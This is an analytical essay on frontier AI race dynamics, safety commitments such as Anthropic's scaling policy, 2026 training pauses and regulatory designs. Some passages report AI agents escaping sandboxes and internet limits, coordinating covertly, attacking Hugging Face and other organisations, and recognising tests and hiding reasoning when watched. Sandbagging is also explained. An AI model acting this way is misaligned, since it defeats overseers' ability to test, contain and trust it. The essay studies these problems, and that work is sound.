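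So a small advance in safety can achieve nothing even when a large one would help. A reckless company that already operates at the limit becomes safer with every advance, however small, so modest safety research may, oddly, do the most good at the least careful companies. This holds only while the limit stays fixed, and safety research that also improves capability, as training on human preferences may have done, could move it.

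When safety research becomes more productive, competing developers probably cancel only part of the benefit by speeding up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing between capability research, safety research and customers. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and nobody changes speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies in the model respond by speeding up, so it falls only to 66%. Across the paper's examples, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

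According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper chips can also help or harm, depending on whether extra computing improves safety or performance faster. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rival often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can reduce it. This may be because the subsidy brings the two closer together, and close races were the dangerous ones in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

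### A disaster that everyone shares

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of even a very large disaster might not frighten everyone into stopping, because a developer that stays out suffers the same disaster as the one that caused it.

Let $V$ be the value of the AI, $\pi$ the chance that it is safe, $D$ the damage to each developer if it isn't, and $I$ the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the two developers can expect

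$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\quad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The damage $D$ appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better than following whenever $\pi V$ is greater than $I$, however large $D$ is.

Suppose $V = 10$, $\pi = 0.5$, $D = 20$ and $I = 1$. The leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 10, so each developer would rather lead. Tan calls the range of values in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which here runs from $V = 2$ to $V = 22$. If the damage $D$ is ten times as large, the region runs from 2 to 202, so a worse disaster doesn't stop the race but means that developers race at an expected loss in more cases.

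A developer that believes it is safer than its rival has a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

$$D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

With $D = 20$ and a ten-point advantage in safety, the premium is 2. The premium grows with $D$, so the developer that most fears a disaster has the most reason to finish first. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is hurrying because of a mistaken belief. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified speeding up in this way.

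The comparison leaves out the case where neither developer deploys, in which both would get 0 in the example instead of losing 6. Tan answers that the race has already begun, so each developer should take its rival's acceleration as given. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players choose beforehand whether to cooperate. In their model, mutual restraint is stable when the expected loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. So the size of the disaster does matter if one developer's restraint can still influence the other.

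In Gan's model the danger does restrain developers, though too weakly. Each of the three companies contributes a third of the total hazard, which is roughly the monthly chances of catastrophe added together. A company that delays alone bears the full cost of its delay but removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, and it may lose the market as well. It accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by all the companies would cut the total hazard by at least

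$$Nr + k(N-1)w.$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $k$ how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and $w$ the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. With $N = 3$, $r = 0.25\%$, $k = 7.5\%$ and $w = 0.5$, this comes to about 8.3% a month. If the companies decided together, 0.25% would be enough.

In Gan's model, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two racing companies and 81% with four. Under a common limit on research, the three companies would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from another group's scenario and then set $k$ so that the companies would choose that speed. These figures therefore aren't evidence that real companies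 are racing, but they show how strong the pull of the market would have to be to explain a race that fast.

Gan also finds that the race disappears if every company publishes all its capability findings immediately, because no company can then get ahead. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues, since receiving a rival's results is different from learning that the rival is close behind. Real companies publish late and withhold a lot, so they would get only part of this benefit.

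### Trust or enforcement

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this may make the situation look harder than it is. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes.

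The best choice also depends on the value of each outcome, which Carlsmith doesn't give. Suppose your victory is worth 1 to you, your rival's victory 0.5, a shared outcome $b$, and extinction 0. Suppose also that you and your rival are equally likely to be first if you both rush, and that the game looks the same from your rival's side.

- If you rush alone, you expect $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.
- If your rival rushes alone, you expect $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$.
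- If you both rush, you expect the average of these, 0.35.
- If you both go slowly, you expect $0.9b$.

| | Rival rushes | Rival goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| You rush | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| You go slowly | 0.20 | $0.9b$ |

You do better by rushing if your rival rushes, because 0.35 is more than 0.20. If your rival goes slowly, you do better by going slowly too when $0.9b$ is more than 0.5, which means $b$ is above about 0.56. The game is then a stag hunt, in which it is stable for both of you to rush or for both of you to go slowly. If $b$ is between about 0.39 and 0.56, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because you would both be better off if you both went slowly, but each of you gains by rushing. If $b$ is below about 0.39, you would both rather rush than both go slowly.

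Carlsmith supposes that the shared outcome is worth something between your victory and your rival's, here between 0.5 and 1. Most of that range gives a stag hunt, but the result depends on the risks. For any $b$ between about 0.64 and 0.89, someone faces a prisoner's dilemma if they think extinction is only 20% likely after their own victory and 30% likely after their rival's. Two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore disagree about which game they are in.

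In a stag hunt, trust can be enough to make going slowly the better choice. If $b = 0.75$, going slowly is better as long as you think there is at least a 46% chance that your rival will too. If $b = 0.6$, that chance must be at least 79%. Pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces that its rival will certainly race gives the rival a reason to race.

In a prisoner's dilemma, even complete trust isn't enough to prevent rushing, because a developer that is certain its rival will go slowly still gains by rushing, so the payoffs have to change. If $b = 0.5$, a penalty of just over 0.05 for rushing turns the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty above 0.15 makes going slowly the better choice whatever the rival does. Shared rules can impose such a penalty, provided someone can verify who is rushing.

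Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation likelier. One is trust. The other four reduce the amount of trust that developers need, as the example with $b = 0.75$ shows if one payoff changes at a time:

| Condition | Change in the example | How sure you need to be that the rival will go slowly |
|---|---|---|
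| No change | | 46% |
| More to gain if both cooperate | 0.675 becomes 0.765 | 36% |
| Less to lose by cooperating alone | 0.20 becomes 0.30 | 22% |
| Less to gain by rushing alone | 0.50 becomes 0.40 | 35% |
| More to lose if both rush | 0.35 becomes 0.25 | 22% |

Better evidence of danger can supply the last of these if it convinces both sides, but some developers won't be convinced. Carlsmith points out that someone who doesn't believe in the danger may rush no matter what others do, and wouldn't want an agreement to slow down. Neither game describes that person, and trust won't make them slow down.

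### What a lone pause costs

A developer with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until the lead runs out. A developer that slows down without a lead falls behind, and the danger from the others remains. When one of the three companies in Gan's model nearly stops its capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction all three could achieve together. If the commercial prize were smaller, rivals might respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

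Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would make a developer that paused alone fall further behind. Rodriguez (2026), on the 80,000 Hours podcast, imagines OpenAI pausing for a month while Anthropic has AI that can do all of its research. Thousands of copies of that AI could work around the clock and make several months' progress before OpenAI resumed.

By the earlier formula, with task lengths doubling every four months, a company level with its rival that pauses for a month falls to 84% of the rival's task length. If the rival's AI researchers work four times as fast as today's teams, the rival makes four months of progress at today's pace in that month, and the company falls to 50%. A lead worth two months of progress at today's pace would last only half a month against such a rival.

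If the paused company later goes through the same acceleration, it stays one month behind its rival, but that month contains more and more progress. Once research is running at eight times today's pace, a company one month behind has AI that can handle tasks only a quarter as long as its rival's can. The lag in months grows only if the leader uses its position to win something the other company can't easily get back, such as customers, investors or the best researchers. Rodriguez thinks companies already lose all three when they hold back.

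These speeds are made up, and nobody knows how fast fully automated research would go. Thousands of AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. If that's right, a month's pause would put the company two months behind instead of four, measured at today's pace. Even so, a company that expects self-improvement to begin soon has a reason to avoid pausing just when a pause might do the most for safety.

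### What companies and people have done

The release of GPT-6 Astra partly supports the race models. After OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. However, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI released Astra even though its testers had said they could not judge the model's safety.

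The pause is evidence against the strictest version of Tan's argument, in which danger makes no difference to a developer in a race. The release fits what the models predict, but it doesn't prove that competition was the reason, since a company without rivals might also have released Astra if it thought the remaining risk was small. OpenAI's rules are more direct evidence, because they have allowed it since 2025 to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

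Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run counts against the idea that no developer will slow down alone. It fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team with a larger lead takes more care. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic in September as winning the race. But OpenAI also paused while it was, on Karpf's account, behind, and two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

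Some experimental evidence supports the same picture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitude to risk alone didn't explain their choices. People playing a game have far less at stake than a company's directors, but the experiment isolates the effect of competition, which nobody can do with real companies.

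Safety staffing is harder to interpret. Tan cites OpenAI's disbanding of its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned, as a sign that speed was taking priority over caution. Closing a team doesn't show how much safety work continued elsewhere in the company, and headcount has become a poorer measure now that AI agents can do some of the research. The number of days each company spends testing a model would be more informative, especially if it fell whenever a rival was about to release something.

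### The race to the top

Competition can also reward care. Buyers who have to pay for a product's failures want fewer of them, as the earlier example of the three designs showed. Some researchers would also rather work for a careful company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top".

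Amodei has described using hiring to interest other companies in responsible practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases this strategy on the view that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build it.

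Anthropic's success shows that a company can have a reputation for care and still do well. Karpf, who is critical of Amodei, reports that Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row. But this doesn't show that customers are paying for safety, since many may just like how well Claude writes software. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, and most of the harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model would fall on strangers.

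Safety practices should spread best by imitation when outsiders can see them and rivals can afford them. Suppose publishing a safety report requires \$5 million of staff time a year and attracts researchers worth \$10 million. A rival will copy the practice even if it doesn't care about safety. But holding back a finished model for six weeks might lose the rival hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, more than any plausible gain in recruiting would offset.

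Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in December 2026 that Anthropic is running two races at once, one on safety and one on capability. To set an example at the frontier, he argued, it has to build systems as capable as anyone's, which pushes its rivals to develop superintelligence faster as well as to copy its safeguards. He thinks even the best current safety practice is badly inadequate, so he doesn't consider the spread of safeguards worth the added speed. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

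Amodei no longer thinks the race to the top is enough. In September 2026 he wrote that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, and that companies now had to improve their models more slowly. Mowshowitz notes that a company can also race to the top from second place. If so, Anthropic could let another company lead on capability and still spread good practice, as long as it stayed close enough for researchers and customers to consider it a real alternative.

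## Committing in advance to stop

A developer under pressure from rivals is badly placed to decide whether to stop once its model is finished and customers are waiting. An if-then commitment lets the developer make that decision earlier. It is a promise to take a stated precaution, such as stopping, if a system reaches a stated capability.

A developer that promises to stop when its models become too dangerous can go as fast as it likes until then, so people who disagree about how soon that will happen can support the same promise. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away expects to give up almost nothing, while someone who thinks they are a year away expects the promise to restrain the developer soon. Staff also know which safeguards they have to finish before a more capable model can be released.

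### The parts of a commitment

A workable commitment needs a capability threshold, a test for it, a required safeguard, a consequence if the safeguard is missing, and someone who decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use a weapon that might do catastrophic damage. This wording comes from version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic lists no change to the threshold in the three later revisions it published by the end of May.

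| Part | Anthropic's answer for this threshold |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree |
| Test | No fixed test; staff argue from whatever evidence they have |
| Required safeguard | Filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, vetting of users who get exemptions, constant searches for jailbreaks, protection of the model's weights |
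| If the safeguard is missing | A public explanation, but a promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy |

If the argument for going ahead depends largely on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve.

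Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, shows the threshold in use. Anthropic judged in September that the model had crossed it but, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. So Anthropic released Fable to the public with filters for biology, and gave only vetted users access to Mythos, which has looser filters. The commitment worked as intended here, since the safeguards were ready and Anthropic did not have to stop.

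Amodei writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a kind of if-then commitment, but it includes no threshold or test, so an outsider could not show that Anthropic had broken it.

A company also has to act some way below the level it considers dangerous, because a model can improve between tests. If the length of task a model can complete doubles every $D$ months and the company tests every $t$ months, the length can grow between tests by a factor of

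$$2^{t/D}.$$

If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests held every three months and 2.8 between tests held every six. The company would have to act when a model reached 59% of the dangerous task length if it tested every three months, and 35% if it tested every six. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That was a sensible reason, but a company that tests less often needs a wider safety margin.

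### Starting with a rough version

Nobody can yet say exactly where these thresholds should be. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should make commitments anyway and improve them as they learn.

He compares AI with nuclear power, where operators estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that could damage the reactor core. With AI and biological weapons, an assessor would need to know which steps a model can help with, for which weapons and attackers, and by how much, and there are no past cases to count. There may be no good answers until a system clearly poses the danger, and risk management in other industries took decades to mature.

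Waiting for maturity therefore means either holding AI back for decades or letting it run without restrictions for decades. Karnofsky finds neither attractive. He would rather companies treated commitments like products, releasing a basic version and fixing what goes wrong. Google DeepMind described its first framework, in 2024, as exploratory. He thinks critics who attack such documents for lacking rigour are missing the point, and would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it settles the questions it left open.

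The argument is convincing for tests. In 2023, Anthropic compared its first policy to "building the airplane while flying it", and defined safeguards in detail only for its current models and the next level of risk. A year later, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then changed its procedures, as Karnofsky would want.

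But a company that can revise its tests can also revise its promise to stop. Customers complain when a product gets worse, which gives companies a reason to improve it. When a commitment starts to hurt the company, the loudest complaints are likely to come from inside, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to weaken the commitment.

### What happened to the promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), a response to a British government proposal, described a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic couldn't meet its own safety procedures. Anthropic thought this was perhaps the most notable part of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures kept the risk acceptable.

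The February 2026 rewrite dropped that general promise. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

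- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

This leaves out the case where a less careful rival is close behind, which is where competition pushes hardest against caution.

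Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also feared that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

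Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and took significant responsibility for it. He pointed out that the company could always revise its policy, and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was at fault for giving people the impression that it had made a binding promise to pause alone. A critic replied in the comments that the old policy had presented itself as unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

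The critic is right about what Anthropic had promised, since the company itself had called the pause its policy's most notable feature. It is harder to say whether the new policy is worse for safety. In Gan's racing model, a near-halt by one company achieved about a quarter of what a joint one would, which is worth having. But a company that is certain to abandon its promise under pressure may do less harm by saying so beforehand.

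OpenAI had already made its own promise conditional in April 2025, when it wrote in its revised *Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It would adjust the requirements only if it first confirmed that the situation had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stayed more protective than the other developer.

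These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly, but they still let it weaken them a lot if it does so publicly. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a rival releases a similar system with safeguards rated 30. OpenAI could lower its own to 31 and still be the more protective of the two. It could also argue that this added little risk, because the rival had already made the capability available. A third company with the same clause could then compare itself with both.

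The old commitments had some effect. Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters to comply with its policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version. So far, such promises seem to have done more to get companies to build safeguards than to make them stop.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped several times in 2026, mostly for reasons their policies hadn't described. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking ability. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

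On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its framework. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its tightened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) describe two further pauses in training that month. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

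On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, when it paused training of its top models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got round limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay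 within its authority.

| Decision | What came before it | What stopped | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack and concern about Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; until 28 August | Over |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by its own models | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Training pause apparently over |
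| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape from internet limits | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in further safeguards | No end reported by 7 October |
| OpenAI, September | Poor results in internal tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Not stated | No new date reported by 7 October |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, on its own account | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Under way in early December |
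| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | First 14 days after training | Applies to each such model |

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in early August are the clearest case of an if-then commitment among these decisions. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, and the company acted before it was sure that Astra had reached that level. The other OpenAI pauses look like responses to events. Axios's headline about rewriting the rules suggests that the existing rules weren't written with a swarm of agents attacking another company in mind.

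Anthropic also seems to have decided on its pretraining delay at the time rather than in advance. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it had. Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause even when its policy didn't require it, and the delay was a use of that freedom.

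The delay halts only part of development. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January. The delay is useful because of these staff moves, which may slow Anthropic's next models more than the six weeks do.

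Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, also reports the 14-day wait, a new if-then commitment. If Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, for two weeks nobody may use it for research into making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. The wait is short, but it covers how fast one model leads to the next, which thresholds for single models can miss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a wider policy framework on the pace of development.

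Neither company has given outsiders much information for measuring the losses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in October in the filing for its stock market listing, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and lose it revenue. Shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. Holding back a finished model may have been a greater sacrifice. Amodei wrote that keeping Mythos back from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

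It is also unclear how much six weeks can improve safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Anthropic's steps a move in the right direction, but thinks many years of slower development are needed to make the risk very small.

### Models that recognise tests

All these commitments depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test can make its results misleading. It can behave better than it would in real use, or it can stay below a threshold by hiding an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

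Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by getting out of it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

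A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at a rate $q$ when it recognises nothing, the measured rate is

$$(1-a)\,q.$$

If Mythos 5.2 recognised half its tests, its true failure rate would be 6.2% instead of the measured 3.1%. It would have to have recognised about 92% of them to be no better than Mythos 5, assuming Mythos 5 recognised none. So recognition alone probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the true failure rate could easily be double the measured one.

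A falling failure rate is a warning sign if models increasingly suspect they are being tested. A company should publish the rates of failure and suspicion together, and compare them with how its models behave in real work. Anthropic already reviews records of internal use and monitors its models during training, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

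Sandbagging undermines an if-then commitment more than a model simply behaving well while it is observed. If a model can build a weapon but deliberately fails the test for that ability, the safeguard never becomes compulsory, and the company has no reason to think it has broken its commitment.

### Thresholds that move

A company can also stay below a threshold by changing it. Anthropic's record has several changes that came close to the moment when they would matter:

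- In 2023 it promised to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It dropped the related promise to define each new level's tests in advance in March 2025, and brought in its third-level safeguards that May.
- Also in May 2025, it decided that those safeguards needn't protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model.
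- On 10 February 2026 it reported that confidently ruling out its threshold for automating AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

None of these changes proves bad faith. Anthropic argued in 2025 that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk the safeguards were meant to reduce. The 2026 policy also calls for evidence that models won't carry out sabotage, so the company didn't simply abandon the old concern. A company also learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, which is when it is hardest to tell whether a revision is honest or convenient.

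A good way to tell them apart is to apply the old and new thresholds to the same model. If only the old one would have required a precaution, the company should say so and explain why the precaution was unnecessary. Outsiders should worry more if the changes nearly always go in the same direction.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a threshold has been crossed. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI research meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, not doubling researchers' productivity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 is still below the threshold, citing METR's estimate of roughly a 1.9-fold acceleration. Because that estimate is so close to two, the decision depends largely on exactly what Anthropic counts and how certain METR can be about a difference of 0.1.

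### Companies that grade themselves

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most of its risk assessments. Both work for the company that would lose money by stopping. Full outside review is required only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and withholds a lot from the public, and Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. A yearly third-party review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

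The same thing happens with smaller goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one goal as completed nearly three months early. The goal was to find weaknesses in the company's biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result. It may well have met the goal, and publishing a target with a date is better than having none. But outsiders would learn more if someone else had run the comparison.

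Pauses are even harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see the training start. The delay is probably real, because a false statement to investors carries legal penalties, but Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. The 14-day wait likewise depends on where Anthropic draws the line between safety and capability research, a line that earlier sections showed can be blurred.

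Some outside checking has begun. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request external reviews, and the reviewers have needed its approval. Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They could see changes to a training schedule that someone relying on press releases could not. But a voluntary promise holds only as long as the company wants to keep it, which is why Amodei now wants Congress to make such commitments law.

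### Tests that come too late

Most testing happens once a model exists, when it may already be able to do harm. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test and the escape of 20 September during training, so a rule about what to do before release would have prevented neither. Someone could also steal the weights, or staff could use the model to help develop its successor, before the assessment was finished. Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model after deciding that the model poses significant new risks, and the company can use the model during that time.

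Companies can tighten the sandbox before they know what a model can do, and treat every model in training as if it had already crossed the next threshold. That would slow the testing of harmless models too. Companies can also test partly trained versions to find a dangerous ability while it is still weak.

The most useful moment to stop is before pretraining, as Anthropic did in November, because there is no model yet that could be stolen or escape. But there is also nothing to test, so a commitment to stop at that point has to rely on a forecast. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to provide one by requiring a buffer. A model would pass as safe only if it would still be below the threshold after training with six times as much effective compute. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to show this, and it dropped the fixed number because nobody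 could predict capabilities well enough to set it with confidence.

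## Common rules for companies

A company that delays a model on its own can lose customers to rivals that don't. A law that makes every company in the country wait equally long removes most of that loss. By the earlier estimate, if a company waits six weeks and its rival doesn't, its model can handle tasks only 79% as long as the rival's can. If both wait, neither falls behind. Customers get the better model six weeks later and can't get it sooner by switching companies. Careful companies can therefore accept far more delay under a common rule than alone, as they do in Gan's model of the race.

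The form of the rule affects whether the leading company keeps its lead. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B. If the rule delays every new model by three months, A stays two months ahead. If neither company may pass a certain level of capability until researchers have solved some safety problem, B catches up while A waits at the limit. Leaders and followers can therefore want different rules even when they agree about the danger.

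### Three tests of a rule

A common rule has to bind the least willing developer. If four companies wait six weeks and a fifth doesn't, the four fall to 79% of the fifth's task length. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa sees "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would never slow down. That is a good objection to a voluntary pause but a weaker one to a law, which doesn't depend on Musk's agreement.

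Someone outside the company also has to be able to check whether it is complying. Otherwise a dishonest company can say it is waiting while it carries on, and the rules delay only the honest companies.

Finally, breaking the rule has to cost more than it gains. If a company gains $B$ by breaking the rule, and the regulator catches it with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $F$, the rule deters a company that cares only about money when

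$$qF > B.$$

Suppose a company can earn an extra \$400 million by releasing a model six weeks early, and the regulator catches one violation in four. The penalty then has to exceed \$1.6 billion to deter the early release. A fine may not be enough if the company expects a lasting lead, which is a reason to give the regulator power to stop a training run before it finishes.

### Five ways to slow development

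| Design | What it does | What triggers it | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checkpoint | Blocks further training or use until the developer demonstrates certain safety properties | A capability threshold | Make the model look weaker in tests, or present a weak safety case persuasively |
| Ceiling on computation | Limits the computing in one training run, or in all of a company's AI research | A count of operations | Use more efficient methods, or move computing to stages the ceiling leaves out |
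| Waiting period | Keeps a new model from helping to build its successors for a fixed time | Completion of a much more capable model | Label capability research as safety research, or improve the model in many small steps |
| Pause | Stops a stated kind of development for everyone | A date or a dangerous discovery | Carry on with everything the pause doesn't cover |
| Ban | Forbids a class of systems permanently | A legal definition | Argue that the system falls outside the definition |

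A checkpoint leaves harmless models alone, but somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough to continue, and companies have found that hard even for their own commitments. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They argue that a company could therefore continue dangerous development with official approval.

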